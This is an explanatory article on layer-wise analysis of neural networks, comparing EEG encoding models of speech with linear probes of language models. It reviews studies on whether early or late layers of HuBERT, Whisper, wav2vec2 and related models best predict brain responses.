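# What a Layer's Predictive Accuracy Shows: Early and Late Layers in Models of Brain Responses to Speech and in Probes of Language Models

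## How a layer is scored against brain activity or against a label

Layer-wise analysis is a family of methods for studying artificial neural networks one layer at a time. A researcher records a trained network's internal state at each layer while it processes speech or text, then measures how well that state predicts something outside the network. In neuroscience, the target is usually the brain activity of a person who hears or reads the same material. In research on language models, it is usually a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Each layer gets a score, and researchers often interpret the best-scoring layer as, for example, corresponding to a certain stage of human hearing or being where the model works out grammar. They disagree about how far the scores support such interpretations.

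### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and they change with every word or sound. The speech model wav2vec2, for example, has 12 main layers, and each produces 768 activations for every frame, a slice of audio about 25 milliseconds long.

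Most current speech and language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers fit together in a way that matters for everything that follows. The network keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the input, meaning each word or word-piece in text, or each frame in audio. A layer makes two additions to that vector. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the step like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

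h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention part has added to it. Because each step only adds to the vector, h(ℓ) equals the original input vector h(0) plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They saw hints that some components cancel earlier content by adding its negative, but the architecture doesn't require it. In the sentence "The letters from my aunt were late," the input vector for "letters" already differs from the one for "letter". If no layer removes that difference, a researcher can still find it at the same position at layer 10, although layers 1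 to 10 did nothing to produce it. "The activations at layer 10" usually means the whole running sum at that point, not the part that layer 10 added.

### What EEG records

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures small changes in voltage at electrodes on the scalp, hundreds or thousands of times a second. It records the timing of brain activity very precisely but is poor at locating it, because each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many brain regions, muscle movement and electrical interference. Alickovic, Dorszewski and colleagues used a typical set-up in *Predicting EEG Responses to Attended Speech via Deep Neural Networks for Speech* (2023). Seventeen Danish speakers sat between two loudspeakers playing different audiobooks at the same time, and attended to one book while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The analysis covered 32 trials of about a minute each. The researchers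 removed signal components that did not come from the brain, kept only fluctuations between 1 and 10 cycles per second, and reduced the recording to 100 samples a second.

Other studies use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, so it locates activity better but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of surgical patients' brains and gives a much cleaner signal than EEG.

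### Fitting an encoding model

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus. Traditional descriptions, such as the speech envelope (roughly, loudness over time) or the spectrogram (energy at each frequency over time), are computed from the sound by fixed rules. Newer studies instead use the activations of one layer of a neural network. The researcher runs the audio the listener heard through the network and resamples the layer's activations so that every EEG sample has a matching row.

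Cortical responses to a sound unfold over several hundred milliseconds, so the voltage at any moment depends on what the listener heard over the last fraction of a second. Researchers therefore give the regression several delayed copies of each feature. Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021) suggest delays from about 0 to 300 milliseconds for cortical responses in their practical guide to the method, *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*. Each delayed copy needs its own weight for every electrode. One model in *The effects of data quantity on performance of temporal response function analyses* (2023) had only two features, but with 117 delays each it needed 234 weights per electrode. At 100 samples a second, the range from 0 to 300 milliseconds takes 31 delays, so a layer with 768 activations would need 23,808 weights per electrode.

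X is the table of delayed features, with a row for each moment and a column for each combination of feature and delay. Y is the EEG, with the same rows and a column for each electrode. The model predicts Y as XW, where W holds the weights. Ordinary least squares picks the W with the smallest squared error, which is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. This tends to work badly for speech because loudness at one moment is much like loudness ten milliseconds later. Neighbouring columns of X are therefore nearly identical, which makes inverting XᵀX unstable, so a tiny change in the data can change the weights greatly. A regression with thousands of columns can also fit noise specific to one recording.

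Ridge regression treats both problems by penalising large weights. It minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, lay out this method together with software that many EEG studies of speech use. The effect is easiest to see with one feature x and one electrode y, where the formula shrinks to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100, then w is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with λ = 100. For a feature that barely varies, with Σx² = 1, the same penalty cuts the weight about a hundredfold. That is the intended behaviour, since least squares is most likely to be fitting noise where the features hardly vary.

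The best λ isn't known in advance, so researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they fit the model on most of the training data, predict the rest, and repeat until every part has been held out once. They then keep the λ that predicts best on average. The range of values they try can greatly affect the result. In an example from the 2021 guide, with EEG from 20 people who listened to Bach melodies, a search that tried no λ below 0.1 gave an average correlation of about 0.025 between predicted and recorded EEG. Extending the search to much smaller values raised the correlation to about 0.06, with the same recordings and the same feature.

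The researcher scores the model on held-out data, which played no part in fitting the weights or choosing λ. Multiplying the held-out features by the fitted weights gives a predicted EEG signal, and the brain score is Pearson's correlation r between the predicted and recorded signals. An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. Some studies report variance explained instead. The meaning of the score also depends on how much the held-out data differ from the training data. In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) treat the level of generalisation as critical to interpreting such a model. Predicting responses to the next minute of the same audiobook is easier than predicting responses to a different speaker telling a different story.

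The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent samples, but EEG samples ten milliseconds apart are not independent. To test whether a score beats chance, the 2021 guide recommends repeatedly pairing the EEG with the wrong stretches of speech to see what scores occur when there is no real relation.

These steps give the brain score of one layer. The researcher repeats them for every other layer and plots the scores from the first layer to the last to get the layer profile. With 12 layers, 64 electrodes and 17 listeners, the profile summarizes 13,056 separate sets of weights in 12 averages.

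### Why a brain score of 0.05 is normal

Alickovic and colleagues ran their audiobooks through HuBERT, a speech model that learns by filling in masked stretches of audio. With the version trained on English, the average brain scores are all close to 0.05, with early layers slightly ahead of late ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the prediction explains once it is on the best scale, so a score of 0.05 means that the model explains about 0.25% of the variance in the recording.

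Most of the variance that the model misses probably can't be predicted from the speech at all. Suppose a recorded signal is the sum of a part that follows the speech and a part unrelated to it. If the first part makes up a share p of the variance, even a perfect model of it can reach a correlation of only √p. If p were 1%, for illustration, the best possible score would be 0.1, and a model that scored 0.05 would have explained a quarter of the variance that follows the speech. The true p is certainly small in scalp recordings of continuous speech, because the "noise" includes all other brain activity as well as interference and movement. In simulations, Crosse and colleagues found that prediction scores fell as they added noise or removed data, even though the true response stayed the same.

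Averaging across electrodes lowers the score further, because some electrodes respond strongly to speech and others hardly respond. Researchers in the field have adapted to these low scores. In *Appropriate data segmentation improves speech encoding models*, Bialas and Lalor (2025) set the threshold for excluding a listener at r = 0.01, where they considered the model to explain effectively nothing. Only one listener fell below it.

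The clearest sign that the problem lies in the EEG comes from reversing the regression. In the toolbox paper, reconstructing the speech envelope from EEG gave far higher correlations than predicting EEG from the envelope, with the same listeners and speech. Reconstruction can combine all the electrodes, and its target is a clean audio signal.

Some studies estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, and compare their models' scores with it. *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans* (2026), a study of responses to images and videos, split repeated trials into two halves and correlated the EEG from one half with the EEG from the other. This gave a lower estimate of the ceiling, and correlating half of the trials with all of them gave an upper estimate. The method only works if people see or hear the same thing repeatedly.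 Someone who listens to an hour of a novel normally hears each passage once, so the ceiling is unknown for many speech studies, and a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.05 is most of the possible score or a small part of it.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations at one layer. In the earlier example, "The letters from my aunt were late", the property could be whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences with this structure, half with singular and half with plural subjects, and varies the second noun so that it doesn't reveal which the subject is ("The letter from my aunts was late"). The researcher then runs the language model on each sentence up to the word before the verb and stores the activations at that word from, say, layer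 7 with the correct label.

The next steps mirror those of the encoding model. The researcher sets aside some of the sentences, perhaps a fifth, and fits the probe on the others. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the weights and offsets that the fitting adjusts, and g converts the result into a prediction. For a classifier, g is usually the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Then the researcher applies the fitted probe to the sentences set aside, counts the correct answers, and repeats the procedure at every layer to get a layer profile.

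A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In this balanced set, guessing gets 50%, so 95% would be impressive. In ordinary text, where perhaps 80% of subjects are singular, a probe that always answered "singular" would get 80% without using the activations. A property is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations more accurately than a stated baseline.

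In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2 to recognise who was speaking and which speech sound was under way in a given frame. At the best layer for each task, the probes reached 94.5% for the speaker and 70.3% for the sound in balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight however common it is. The tasks differ in difficulty and in number of categories, so the gap does not show that the speaker is the more important of the two in wav2vec2. Accuracy for speech sounds rose from the early layers to the middle ones and dropped in the final layers, while accuracy for the speaker dipped in the middle and was higher towards the end. A layer profile therefore depends on the target as well as the network, and changing the label can move the peak.

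### The two scores side by side

In neuroscience, an encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus, and a decoding model predicts the stimulus or a label from brain activity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) equates probes with decoding models, with the artificial network in place of the brain. A probe and a brain encoding model built on a network therefore have opposite names, but both take the network's activations as input and differ only in whether they predict a label or brain activity.

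| | Encoding model of EEG | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One layer's activations, at several delays | One layer's activations, usually without delays |
| Target | Voltage at electrodes on a listener's scalp | A label that the researcher chose |
| Main source of error in the target | Noise and unrelated brain activity | Mistakes in labelling |
| Score on held-out data | Correlation r | Accuracy, or R² for a numerical property |
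| Usual comparison | EEG paired with the wrong speech | Always giving the commonest label |
| Example | About 0.05 (Alickovic and colleagues) | 70.3% and 94.5% (Shen and colleagues) |

The encoding model uses a layer's activations to predict a noisy measurement of brain activity. Researchers don't choose what the brain responds to, so a brain score doesn't show which property of the speech the layer's activations track. A layer could score 0.05 by tracking loudness, speech sounds, the beginnings of words, or some combination of these. A probe predicts a label the researcher supplied, so its score is tied to a known property. That label is also usually much less noisy than a voltage.

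A probe's score does not measure how much of a layer's activity the property accounts for. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, attribute this to the direction of prediction. Predicting a label from activations tests whether the label can be recovered, regardless of what else makes the activations vary, whereas predicting the activations from the label measures how much of their variation the label explains. Shen and colleagues made both kinds of prediction with a version of wav2vec2 that they had trained further to identify speakers. A probe could still recognise speech sounds fairly well from the top layers, but information about speech sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers' activations.

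### Four claims about one layer

Suppose the probe for singular and plural subjects does best at layer 7, where it gets 95% right. A natural summary, "layer 7 handles agreement between subject and verb", combines at least four claims.

One is that the property is *available* at layer 7, meaning that a probe can predict from the activations at "aunt" whether the sentence began with "The letters" or "The letter". This may be just as true at layers 3 and 11.

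Another is that the property is *easiest to read out* at layer 7, meaning that the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, makes fewer mistakes there than at any other layer. A different kind of probe might make the fewest mistakes at a different layer.

Saying that the property is *computed* at layer 7 means that layer 7 itself adds it to the residual stream. This would mean that the vector for "aunt" does not yet encode that the subject is plural when it reaches layer 7, and that the layer's attention copies that information from "letters" or its MLP derives it from other content. The probe, however, used the whole residual stream, which also includes what earlier layers added.

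Finally, someone may mean that the model *uses* the property from layer 7 to produce its output. Later layers use the plural marking in layer 7's activations, which makes the model give "were" a higher probability than "was". If a researcher erased only the plural marking at layer 7, the model would more often continue with "was".

The four can differ within a single network. Suppose attention at layer 4 copies the plural marking from "letters" to "aunt", and the next three layers happen to make the copy stand out more clearly. At layer 9, another attention component determines the verb using the information at the position of "letters" rather than the copy. The marking is then available at "aunt" from layer 4, which put it there, and is easiest to read out there at layer 7, but the model never uses that copy.

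A brain score raises the same four claims, but the property is unnamed. Suppose people listen to the sentence about the letters, and layer 5 of a speech model predicts their EEG better than any other layer. Some property in layer 5's activations then varies with the listeners' responses, and ridge regression recovers it better from layer 5 than from other layers. The property might be the plural ending of "letters" or the jump in loudness at the start of the word. A researcher might go on to claim that layer 5 computes this property, that the speech model relies on it to fill in masked audio, or, more boldly, that the listener's brain has a matching stage of processing.

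## What studies of EEG responses to speech found about early and late layers

EEG studies disagree about which layers of a speech network best predict a listener's brain activity. Early layers did best in one study, while in others the match with EEG peaked in the middle of the network or kept improving up to the last layer. The speech model HuBERT peaked at layer 5 in one study and at layer 9 in another. Correlations often differ by only a few thousandths between layers, so the ranking depends heavily on how each team recorded the EEG and compared and tested the layers.

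### Early layers ahead in HuBERT

Alickovic and colleagues tried two versions of HuBERT, one trained on English and one on Danish. With each version, the encoding models predicted the 17 Danish listeners' EEG from the activations for the audiobook they attended to, not the competing one.

The English-trained version of HuBERT had a brain score of 0.051 at layer 1, 0.054 at layer 5 and 0.050 at layer 12. Squared, these scores correspond to about 0.26%, 0.29% and 0.25% of the variance in the EEG. The last layer therefore explained 0.04 percentage points less of the variance than the best layer, a relative drop of about a seventh. The traditional speech envelope scored 0.042, or about 0.18% of the variance. Replacing the envelope with layer 5 raised the score by 0.012, three times the difference between layers 5 and 12.

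The Danish-trained version did worse, even though Danish was the listeners' own language. Its score fell with depth from 0.035 to 0.015, or from about 0.12% of the variance to 0.02%. This drop was five times as large as the English-trained version's drop from layer 5 to layer 12. Even the Danish-trained version's best score was below the envelope's.

The researchers tested the effect of depth with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether groups differ by more than expected from the variation within them. Layers 1 to 5 scored significantly higher than layers 6 to 12. The researchers do not state whether this test covered one version of HuBERT or both. If it covered both, the steep fall in the Danish-trained version could account for most of the result, which would then show little about the much flatter English-trained profile. The boundary between the groups also comes right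 after the best layer. This placement favours the early group if the researchers chose it after seeing the scores.

They also don't state whether each data point in the ANOVA was a listener, an EEG channel or something else. Their t-tests used the 64 channels as data points. Unlike a test over listeners, a test over channels doesn't show whether a difference would probably recur in other people, because all the channels come from the same 17 heads and neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity.

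Whether a difference is significant can depend on whether the test treats listeners or channels as its data points. The t statistic is the average difference divided by s/√n, where s is the spread of the differences and n is the number of data points. Suppose, for illustration, that early layers beat late ones by 0.004 on average, and that this difference has a spread of 0.010 across the 17 listeners. Then t is about 1.6, which is not significant. If the researcher instead averages the same recordings over listeners first, and the spread across the 64 channels is 0.004, t is 8. A few unusual listeners could produce this whole difference, because their data are part of the average at every channel.

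For the English-trained version, the scores support the claim that early layers predict EEG about as well as late ones. The evidence that early layers predict it better is weaker, because it depends on small differences and a test whose details are unclear.

### Scores that rise with depth in Whisper

In *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, Anderson, Davis and Lalor (2024) found the opposite trend in Whisper, a speech recognition system. Whisper's encoder turns audio into a series of vectors, and its decoder turns those vectors into written words. The researchers used only the encoder, which has six main layers in the version they mostly studied.

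The EEG came from 19 people, each wearing 128 electrodes, who listened to about an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*. A filter kept only fluctuations between 0.5 and 8 Hz (cycles per second). Whisper normally processes 30 seconds of audio at once, so its activations for an early word can reflect words that come later. To prevent this, the researchers gave it only the audio that a listener would already have heard, up to 30 seconds at a time. They also reduced each layer's 512 activations to ten numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They calculated these directions from 14 other stories so that the directions would not be specific to this audiobook.

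An encoding model that used the speech envelope and its rises in loudness had a brain score of 0.041. Adding Whisper's last layer raised the score to 0.056, which nearly doubled the variance explained, from 0.17% to 0.31%. Deeper layers also tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its score, calculated separately for each of the 19 listeners, averaged 0.77 and was significantly above zero.

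A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much they rise. If successive layers scored 0.0500, 0.0501, 0.0502 and so on, the rank correlation would be 1. The correlation of 0.77 therefore shows that deeper layers tended to score higher in most listeners, but the improvement may have been small.

Accuracy might rise with depth because late layers suit the regression better for reasons unrelated to language. For example, their activations might be smoother, or ten components might capture more of them. Anderson and colleagues had a second set of recordings that bears on this, in which 27 people heard two audiobooks at once, one in each ear, and attended to one of them. Fifteen attended to one book and 12 to the other. The researchers could therefore predict the same EEG twice, once from Whisper's activations for the attended book and once from those for the ignored book.

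The rank correlation between layer depth and score was 0.78 for the attended book, almost the same as with a single talker, and −0.26 for the ignored book, where early layers did slightly better. Both analyses used the same network, regression and EEG, so a general advantage of late layers in the regression would have appeared for both books. The rise for the attended book must therefore depend on how the listener processed the speech. Anderson and colleagues had expected scores for ignored speech to stay flat across layers, reasoning that the brain processes it more superficially, and the slight fall also fits that explanation.

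Whisper's layers 4 to 6 also improved on the envelope for attended speech, but its earlier layers did not. No layer improved on it for ignored speech.

### What the last layer of Whisper adds

The 2024 study also examined why Whisper's late layers predict well. Adding activations from GPT-2, an older language model that predicts the next word of a text, improved the scores of Whisper's early layers, up to layer 4, but not those of layers 5 and 6. With GPT-2 added, the scores no longer rose reliably with depth (the average rank correlation was 0.14, not significantly different from zero). Much of the late layers' advantage therefore seems to come from information that is also in a text model.

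This information is not necessarily word meaning. To align GPT-2's activations with the EEG, the researchers held them constant for the length of each word and set them to zero in silences. The resulting features also mark where words begin and end, so some of the overlap with Whisper could come from word timing.

When Whisper received only half a second of audio at a time, the last layer's score was 0.051, compared with 0.056 for ten seconds. The extra context, which spans many words, therefore added about a fifth to the variance explained. The researchers also averaged the last layer's activations over each word, which removes everything that changes within the word. In a model that also contained the envelope and a measure of how unexpected each word was, this lowered the score from 0.059 to 0.056. The averaging should have made little difference if the last layer had predicted EEG only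 by identifying words, so the layer evidently also holds some finer detail about speech sounds that varies with the EEG.

The timing of the responses also suggests a mixture. When the model could use only one delay, Whisper's last layer predicted the EEG best at 63 milliseconds, between the envelope at 31 and GPT-2 at 125. The measure of unexpected words predicted it best much later, at 406 milliseconds.

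### Middle layers ahead in HuBERT and wav2vec2

Anderson and colleagues then ran HuBERT and wav2vec2 on the single-talker recordings and compared them with a larger version of Whisper, so that all three networks had 12 layers. Whisper again did best at its last layer, with a score of 0.057. wav2vec2 did best at layer 7, with a score of 0.055, which was not significantly different from Whisper's. HuBERT did best at layer 9.

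The researchers explain the different shapes by what each network learned to do. Whisper's encoder has to pass on information that the decoder can turn into words, so its last layer should be the most word-like. HuBERT and wav2vec2 learned to identify masked sounds. Their middle layers may build up information about words because it helps them guess the missing sounds, and their last layers may then turn it back into information about sound. Earlier research had linked layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec2 to word meaning. The researchers presume that the loss of such information causes the drop in the last layers, but the EEG study did not test this. They also judged the difference in shape by eye and report no test of whether layer 9 of HuBERT reliably predicts EEG responses better than the layers next to it.

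If the explanation is right, a layer's number means little by itself. In Whisper, layer 12 passes its output to a component that produces words, while in HuBERT it identifies sounds, so "late" refers to different kinds of processing in the two networks.

### Recurrent networks and audio language models

Deep Speech, an older speech-to-text network, also matched EEG best at a late layer. Hashemnia, Grasse and colleagues studied it in *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics* (2021). The network has five hidden layers, and the fourth is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one moment to the next. Fifteen native English speakers heard 25 short recordings four times each.

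The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead of an encoding model. They measured how much the EEG differed between every pair of recordings, which gives 300 differences for 25 recordings. They did the same with each layer's activations and then correlated the two lists. The correlation is high if recordings that produce similar EEG also produce similar activations. Unlike an encoding model, RSA fits no weights, so it can't give more weight to the few activations that matter for EEG and ignore the rest.

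The similarity to EEG rose through the early layers and peaked at the recurrent one. It did not rise in 100 untrained versions of the network, so the pattern depended on what the network had learned. Only the recurrent layer was significantly more similar to EEG than the untrained versions were (p = 0.011, compared with p = 0.07 for the fifth layer), and this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing five layers, which requires p below 0.01. Hashemnia and colleagues also found that the recurrent layer follows the speech envelope much as EEG does, but they note that they could not separate the effect of recurrence from that of being near the top of the network, a problem that also affects the peak in similarity.

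The widest comparison covers 12 audio language models, which join a speech encoder to a large language model. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, compared the models' layers with EEG from 49 people who heard a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 19 people who heard parts of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The second dataset appears to be the single-talker recordings that Anderson and colleagues used. The comparison used eight similarity measures, including several versions of RSA that compare pairs of moments within a sentence. Only seven of the measures were distinct, because the RV coefficient and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) are the same formula for centred data and gave identical results.

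The best layer often depended on the measure. For the basic version of Baichuan-Audio and the *Alice* recordings, it was layer 2 by Spearman RSA, which compares the rank order of the differences. It was about layer 17 by the RV coefficient and about layer 26 by an estimate of mutual information. A version trained further to follow instructions peaked at its last layer by Spearman RSA. Qwen2-Audio peaked around layer 30 on every measure.

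Some of this disagreement probably arises because scores differ little between layers. In Llama-Omni, Kendall's correlation peaked at layer 3 and Spearman RSA at layer 16, although both compare rank order in the same two lists. Kendall's correlation was almost as high at layer 16 as at layer 3, so a tiny change in the scores was enough to move the peak by 13 layers.

For some models, the peak layer also depended on the recordings. By Spearman RSA, GLM-4-Voice peaked at its last layer with the *Alice* recordings and at layer 10 with the other set, while Llama-Omni peaked at layers 16 and 5, respectively. Yang and colleagues describe the peak positions as broadly stable across the two sets, which is true of Qwen2-Audio and some other models but not of these two.

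There are two reasons to be careful when comparing these results with the others. First, the layer numbers refer to the language model, which receives its input from a complete speech encoder, so layer 2 of Baichuan-Audio comes after a great deal of processing and isn't comparable with layer 2 of HuBERT. Second, the significance test is lenient. Yang and colleagues estimated chance similarity by shuffling individual moments in time. Shuffling destroys the gradual change over time that EEG and activations both show, so the real data can show greater similarity than the shuffled data even if the EEG does not follow the speech at all. Pairing the EEG with the wrong sentence would have avoided this problem.

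| Study | Listeners and task | Network | Comparison with EEG | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alickovic and colleagues | 17, attending to one of two talkers | HuBERT, English-trained | Encoding model | 5 of 12, nearly flat |
| Alickovic and colleagues | The same 17 | HuBERT, Danish-trained | Encoding model | Early, then a steep fall |
| Anderson and colleagues | 19, one talker | Whisper, small version | Encoding model | 12 of 12 |
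| Anderson and colleagues | The same 19 | wav2vec2 | Encoding model | 7 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | The same 19 | HuBERT | Encoding model | 9 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | 27, attended talker | Whisper, base version | Encoding model | 6 of 6 |
| Anderson and colleagues | The same 27, ignored talker | Whisper, base version | Encoding model | Slight fall with depth |
| Hashemnia and colleagues | 15, one talker | Deep Speech | RSA | 4 of 5 |
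| Yang and colleagues | 49 and 19, one talker | 12 audio language models | Eight similarity measures | From first to last, depending on model, measure and recordings |

### Why HuBERT peaked at layer 5 in one study and layer 9 in another

HuBERT allows the most direct comparison in the table, because both teams used the same architecture and fitted encoding models. The difference between their best layers may be mostly noise. The English-trained profile in the Danish study was almost flat, so ordinary noise could move its peak by several layers, and neither team reported a test that its best layer beat the other team's. But the studies also differ in at least five ways that could shift the peak, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

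Alickovic and colleagues applied an English-trained HuBERT to Danish listening, while Anderson and colleagues used English audiobooks. If HuBERT's upper layers learn patterns specific to English words, they should predict responses to Danish less well, and the peak should move towards the early layers, which deal more with sound. The Danish-trained version provides a partial test. Its late layers should have been closer to the early ones in accuracy, but they fell further behind. A language mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have had an effect, because two separately trained networks can differ in the amount and quality of their training audio as well as in its language. The low scores also suggest that the Danish-trained version was a worse model of these listeners in general. Training language does affect how well a network predicts brain activity.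 In fMRI, *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) found that wav2vec2 models trained on a foreign language beat one trained on sounds other than speech by 0.002, but that result concerns the size of the score, not the position of the peak.

The Danish listeners had to follow one talker while another spoke, whereas the layer 9 peak comes from people who heard only one talker. Difficult listening could weaken the brain's responses to words more than its responses to sound, which would favour early layers. Synigal, Anderson and Lalor (2026) provide indirect evidence for this in *Electrophysiological Indices of Hierarchical Speech Processing Differentially Reflect the Comprehension of Speech*. They played an audiobook to 25 people in quiet and at four levels of background noise, and measured how much each feature of the speech contributed to predicting EEG after accounting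 for the others. As the noise grew louder, the contributions of speech sounds and of unexpected words shrank faster than those of acoustic features, and the contribution of the spectrogram hardly changed. But the noise was a steady hiss, which masks speech differently from a second voice.

More direct evidence shows that a second talker does not always produce an early peak. In Whisper, accuracy rose with depth as consistently for attended speech with two talkers as for speech with one, and the early layers no longer improved on the envelope. *Improved Decoding of Attentional Selection in Multi-Talker Environments* (2023) also found that the middle layers of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, generally best predicted recordings from inside the skull. However, Anderson and colleagues did not run HuBERT on their two-talker recordings, and they played each talker to a separate ear. The Danish listeners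 heard both voices from loudspeakers, so each ear received a mixture. If this made it harder to keep attending to the right talker, listeners ignored some of the "attended" speech, and the Whisper results suggest that early layers do relatively better for ignored speech. Nobody has tested that explanation for HuBERT.

The Danish study filtered its EEG to keep fluctuations between 1 and 10 Hz. Anderson and colleagues kept those between 0.5 and 8 Hz because researchers commonly link low frequencies to the processing of speech sounds and words. A phrase often lasts longer than a second, so responses that follow phrases could fall partly below 1 Hz, and the Danish filter would have removed that part. If late layers predict those responses, this would have lowered their scores. This is conjecture, since neither team reported HuBERT's profile with both filters. Hashemnia and colleagues split their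 EEG into bands 2 Hz wide and found that similarity increased with depth in almost all of them. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of the filter, because their recordings also lacked everything below 1 Hz.

Anderson and colleagues reduced each layer to its first ten principal components, while Alickovic and colleagues report no such reduction. PCA keeps the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, and these need not be the ones that predict EEG. If the useful information were in layer 5's 15th component and layer 9's third, keeping only ten components would remove it from layer 5 but not from layer 9. The peak in predictive accuracy would then move to layer 9 because of the reduction.

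Leaving out the reduction creates a different problem, because the model then has few samples for each weight. With all 768 activations, each electrode needs 23,808 weights, and the 32 minutes of Danish recordings contain about 192,000 samples, or at most eight per weight. Ten components with 25 delays need only 250 weights, and an hour of EEG at 32 samples per second gives more than 400 samples for each. Ridge regression has to shrink the larger set of weights strongly, which lowers predictive accuracy most when the useful information is in directions that vary little. Layers can differ in how much of their useful information is in such directions, so the shape of the profile can change with or without the reduction.

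Anderson and colleagues checked their choice of ten components by also trying 20 and 40, and found diminishing returns. That supports ten as a reasonable number for Whisper, but it does not show where HuBERT would peak with all 768 activations. The study of WavLM kept 100 components and still found the middle layers best, which makes it less likely that a middle peak appears only when the number of components is drastically reduced.

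The best layer also depends on how a scalp electrode mixes signals from different parts of the brain, even when the brain and the network stay the same. Suppose an electrode records two independent sources, one that follows sound and one that follows words. An early layer explains 50% of the variance in the sound source and 10% in the word source, while a middle layer explains 45% in each. If the sound source contributes twice as much variance to the recording as the word source, the early layer explains 2 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.10 units and the middle layer explains 2 × 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.35, so the middle layer predicts the recording better. If the sound source contributes eight times as much, the early layer predicts it better, explaining 4.10 units compared with 4.05.

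The two studies may well have recorded different blends of signals, because one used 64 electrodes and the other 128, and filters also change the blend. Neither team separated the sources, so this remains a conjecture about HuBERT. Mixing doesn't always produce an early peak, since Whisper's last layer was the best predictor at every electrode, including those that researchers usually associate with processing sound. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from EEG whether their mixture of word and sub-word information comes from one intermediate stage in the brain or from separate areas whose signals blend at the scalp.

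Much of the uncertainty would be easy to reduce because the recordings that Anderson and colleagues used are public and include both one-talker and two-talker listening. Running HuBERT on both sets, with each filter and with and without the reduction to ten components, would show how much each choice moves the peak. Only testing the effect of language would require new recordings or a better Danish model.

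## The view that the best-predicting layer reveals the stage of processing

Many researchers who compare networks with brains treat the best-predicting layer as a measure of how far processing has advanced. If layer 10 of a speech network predicts a brain region's responses better than the other layers, they infer that the region responds to features about as far removed from raw sound as those in layer 10. A single best layer is weak evidence for this, because some layer must score highest even when all the differences are noise. The main evidence for the view is therefore an ordered match between layers and the brain, with early layers best predicting early regions or early responses and later layers best predicting later ones.

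The more brain regions a study compares, the less likely it is that their best-predicting layers will match the order of processing by chance. If peaks fell on layers at random, two regions would peak in the right order half the time and four regions one time in 24, ignoring ties. Scalp EEG blends signals from many regions, so most of this evidence comes from fMRI, MEG and electrodes inside the skull.

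### An order across regions of the auditory cortex

In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a two-second speech clip, and which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. Background noise made both tasks harder. The pathway for each task had 12 layers, and the two pathways shared the first seven.

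The researchers then played the network 165 everyday sounds and used each layer to predict how eight people's brains had responded to the same sounds in an fMRI scanner. Because fMRI is too slow to follow a two-second sound, they averaged each activation over the sound and predicted one number per sound for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They fitted the regression on half the sounds and tested it on the other half. The network explained 69.9% of the variance in the typical voxel, compared with 55.1% for a standard model built from acoustic filters. These figures are far higher than those from EEG partly because the researchers corrected them for noise in the recordings.

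The network's intermediate layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive information about sound, while deeper layers best predicted responses in the areas around it. Kell and colleagues reason that each layer applies further nonlinear operations to the sound, so a layer's depth can be used to measure how complex a brain region's responses are.

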